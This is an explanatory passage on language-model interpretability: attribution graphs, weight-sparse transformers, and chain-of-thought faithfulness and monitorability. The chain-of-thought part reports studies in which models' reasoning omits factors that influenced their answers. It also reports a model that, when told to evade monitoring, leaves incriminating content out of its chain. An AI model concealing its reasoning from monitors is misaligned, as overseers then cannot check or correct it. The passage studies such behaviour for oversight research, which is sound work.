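A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from a prompt to an output. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to try to show this for one token at a time.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of some of the model's layers instead of reconstructing activations. Replacing the neurons in those layers with the transcoder's features gives a "replacement model", a surrogate that imitates the original's intermediate steps as well as its output. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the easiest tokens didn't count. Ameisen and colleagues note that errors can compound from layer to layer, much as a surrogate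 driver's mistakes can compound from step to step.

For a particular prompt, they correct the replacement model by adding whatever its features missed and copying the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original. They then draw a graph in which each node is an active feature, a token, an output or a correction. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

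$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its input, like the terms of the bank's additive score.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

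The graph is local and post-hoc, and its target is one token. It matches the model's output perfectly, but the corrections guarantee this, so evidence of its fidelity has to come from changing the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Predictions were reasonably good for effects one layer later, but got much worse over many layers.

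Making a graph small enough to read also loses information. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the important input to each node comes from features instead of unexplained corrections. For one prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 reduced this score from 0.87 to 0.58. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also leaves out how the model forms its attention patterns. For example, when the model is given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, it picks the option with 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

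Even an explanation of one token can involve words that the model hasn't written yet. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between them. Suppressing these features changed the probability of the last word only when it was done at that position. The features also influence the words leading up to the rhyme. Explaining a word in the middle of the line may therefore require mentioning the rhyme, just as explaining a push to the left in Mountain Car requires mentioning the climb to the right. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

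Because the features are the same for every prompt, a map of all the connections between them could in principle be a global explanation. The raw connection strengths $V_{st}$ are misleading, though, because two features that are never active together can still have a strong connection on paper. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each connection by how much the features are active together:

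$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Many more of the top connections then make sense, but averaging over inputs again hides some real effects. If feature $s$ always switches feature $t$ off, $a_s a_t$ is zero on every input, so the weighted connection is zero however strong the effect is.

Narrowing the range of inputs worked better. On 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, most connections between the relevant features were understandable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers ending in 5. The map of these connections is global for small sums, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs for single prompts as only locally valid.

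### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also restrict the model before training, as a bank does when it chooses a small decision tree. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

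They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the output.

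The restriction makes the model intrinsically interpretable, but finding the circuits is a separate, post-hoc step. The researchers also interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day. A better label is "intrinsic model, circuits extracted post-hoc". The scope of a circuit is a task, which is wider than one prompt and narrower than the model. Only some nodes in the quotation circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data.

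A circuit for one task can still predict behaviour on new inputs. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model effectively averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

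In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for global explanations of single weights. They removed a weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing what those places had in common. For example, one weight in a model trained on simple stories mattered mostly around words like "called" and "shouted".

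A rule passed the test if putting the weight back only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and putting it back everywhere else undid at most 25%. In the table, "same text" means the text used to write the rules, and the stricter test averages over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights that pass on the same text | Weights that reliably pass on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
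| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. Restricting the models clearly helped, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that works across the training data. A rule can easily fit the text it came from without describing the weight, as the drop from 12.0% to 0.4% shows.

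Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to build leading models this way. Instead, they trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. Here the sparse model is a post-hoc surrogate, even though it has the same restricted form. As with the racing program and the distilled loan tree, the label depends on which model produces the output.

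### Chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought. It is a local explanation of one answer, but its timing is hard to classify. If $c$ is the chain, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c).$$

The argument for calling the chain "intrinsic" is that $c$ appears in the last term. The model takes its own chain as input when it generates the answer, so the chain can be part of the calculation, and nobody has to analyse the model afterwards to get it. But $x$ also appears in that term, so a language model, unlike a strict concept bottleneck model, can use facts from the prompt that are missing from its chain. The model's form does not guarantee that the chain is complete or true.

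A chain of thought could be called "post-hoc" because the model may have settled on an answer internally before it starts writing the chain. The chain would then be "post-hoc" in Søgaard's sense of "after the prediction", even though it appears before the answer on the page.

If we describe the model as a policy, its chain of thought is a series of actions and therefore part of the behaviour to be explained, like the car's detour up the left-hand hill. Observing these actions doesn't reveal everything that influenced them.

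Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that chains of thought fail as explanations when the model doesn't need them, but that people can monitor the model through them when it does. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with four language models on tasks such as medical diagnosis. They counted a chain as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without one. Then they compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient.

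Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The patient's sex must then have contributed to at least

$$R = \frac{0.50 - 0.40}{0.50} = 20\%$$

of the correct answers. If only 2% of the chains behind those answers mention it as a reason, the monitorability score is $0.02/0.20 = 0.1$, where 1 is the maximum. In the actual diagnosis task, patient sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers with a necessary chain, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence.

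This is possible because a model can need its chain for one part of a task and not for another. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account without writing about it. Bürger and colleagues also found failures when the model needed the chain to process the fact in question. They expect chains to become reliable when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on that fact, but they didn't test this.

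The results rule out the simplest version of the post-hoc account, since the models couldn't have given those answers without a chain. They also show that a necessary chain can leave out important reasons. However, each chain is a local explanation of one answer, and the method tests faithfulness by comparing many answers, so it can't establish whether a particular chain left something out.

A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without being a faithful explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the chain (legibility) and whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the output (coverage), and treats faithfulness as a separate property. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from three open models. When the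 models reasoned about security flaws, the researchers found internal signals that influenced the output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common category. In a second study, the models answered factual questions with a hint from an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but the researchers found no compact mechanism behind the change in seven analyses of the models' internals.

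Monitorability also differs between models. A diffusion language model refines many tokens together over several steps, so parts of the answer could in principle settle before the reasoning that appears above them. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds one such model about as monitorable as the ordinary model Gemma, although its chains of thought are shorter.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't measure how often its chains mislead in ordinary use. OpenAI also found the model less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions. Still, the more control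 a model has over its chain, the weaker the case for treating the chain as a direct record of its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain.

A change in architecture could make chains of thought less necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing a token. The safety experts it quoted were less worried about Astra itself than that it would set a precedent leading to models whose reasoning steps are completely opaque.

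"Intrinsic" and "post-hoc" both imply too much about an explanation written before the answer. A better description would include only what the evidence supports, such as "local, written before the answer, necessary for this task, rarely mentions patient sex". An explanation requested after the answer is post-hoc.

### How reviews sort these methods

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* keeps both axes. Reviews of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, tend to use other categories. Bereska and Gavves describe four paradigms. Behavioural methods compare inputs with outputs, attributional methods use gradients to trace an output to parts of the input, and concept-based methods look inside the network for ideas people already have. Mechanistic methods start from features and connections and build up to the causes of behaviour.

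These categories mostly concern how a method works, so each can contain both local and global explanations. They also depend partly on researchers' aims. Bereska and Gavves say that mechanistic interpretability is distinguished mainly by its researchers' ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely and their motivation to make AI safe. Two people using the same technique could therefore belong to different paradigms because their aims differ.

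Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's history into three threads that sometimes overlap: building models that are interpretable by design, explaining why a model made a particular decision, and explaining how a model solves a general class of problems (mechanistic interpretability). In Puiutta and Veith's four-cell taxonomy, these roughly match the intrinsic and global, post-hoc and local, and post-hoc and global cells, respectively. The following table classifies the methods in this section by both reviews' definitions.

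| Method | Paradigm | Thread | Scope | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Mechanistic | General problems | Global, over the texts used to fit it | Post-hoc |
| Attribution graph | Attributional and mechanistic | Particular decisions and general problems | Local, one token | Post-hoc |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Mechanistic | Design and general problems | One task per circuit | Intrinsic model, post-hoc circuits |
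| Chain of thought | Behavioural, if a monitor only reads it | Particular decisions | Local, one answer | Disputed |

The newer categories have borderline cases too. An attribution graph traces one output back to the prompt, as attributional methods do, but through the network's internal features. Weight-sparse transformers belong to the design thread because of how researchers train them, and to the mechanistic thread because of what researchers want to learn from them.

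Sharkey and colleagues also discuss intrinsic interpretability as a way to avoid the errors and other drawbacks of sparse autoencoders. Besides sparse weights, developers could make fewer neurons active at once or divide the network into specialised modules. Many attempts to make activations interpretable have performed worse than ordinary models, and superposition has often persisted in some form. Training an ordinary model first and then fine-tuning it to be more readable takes fewer resources. The restriction then comes after the original training but before anyone uses the final model. If the fine-tuned model produces the answers, "intrinsic" is the better label.
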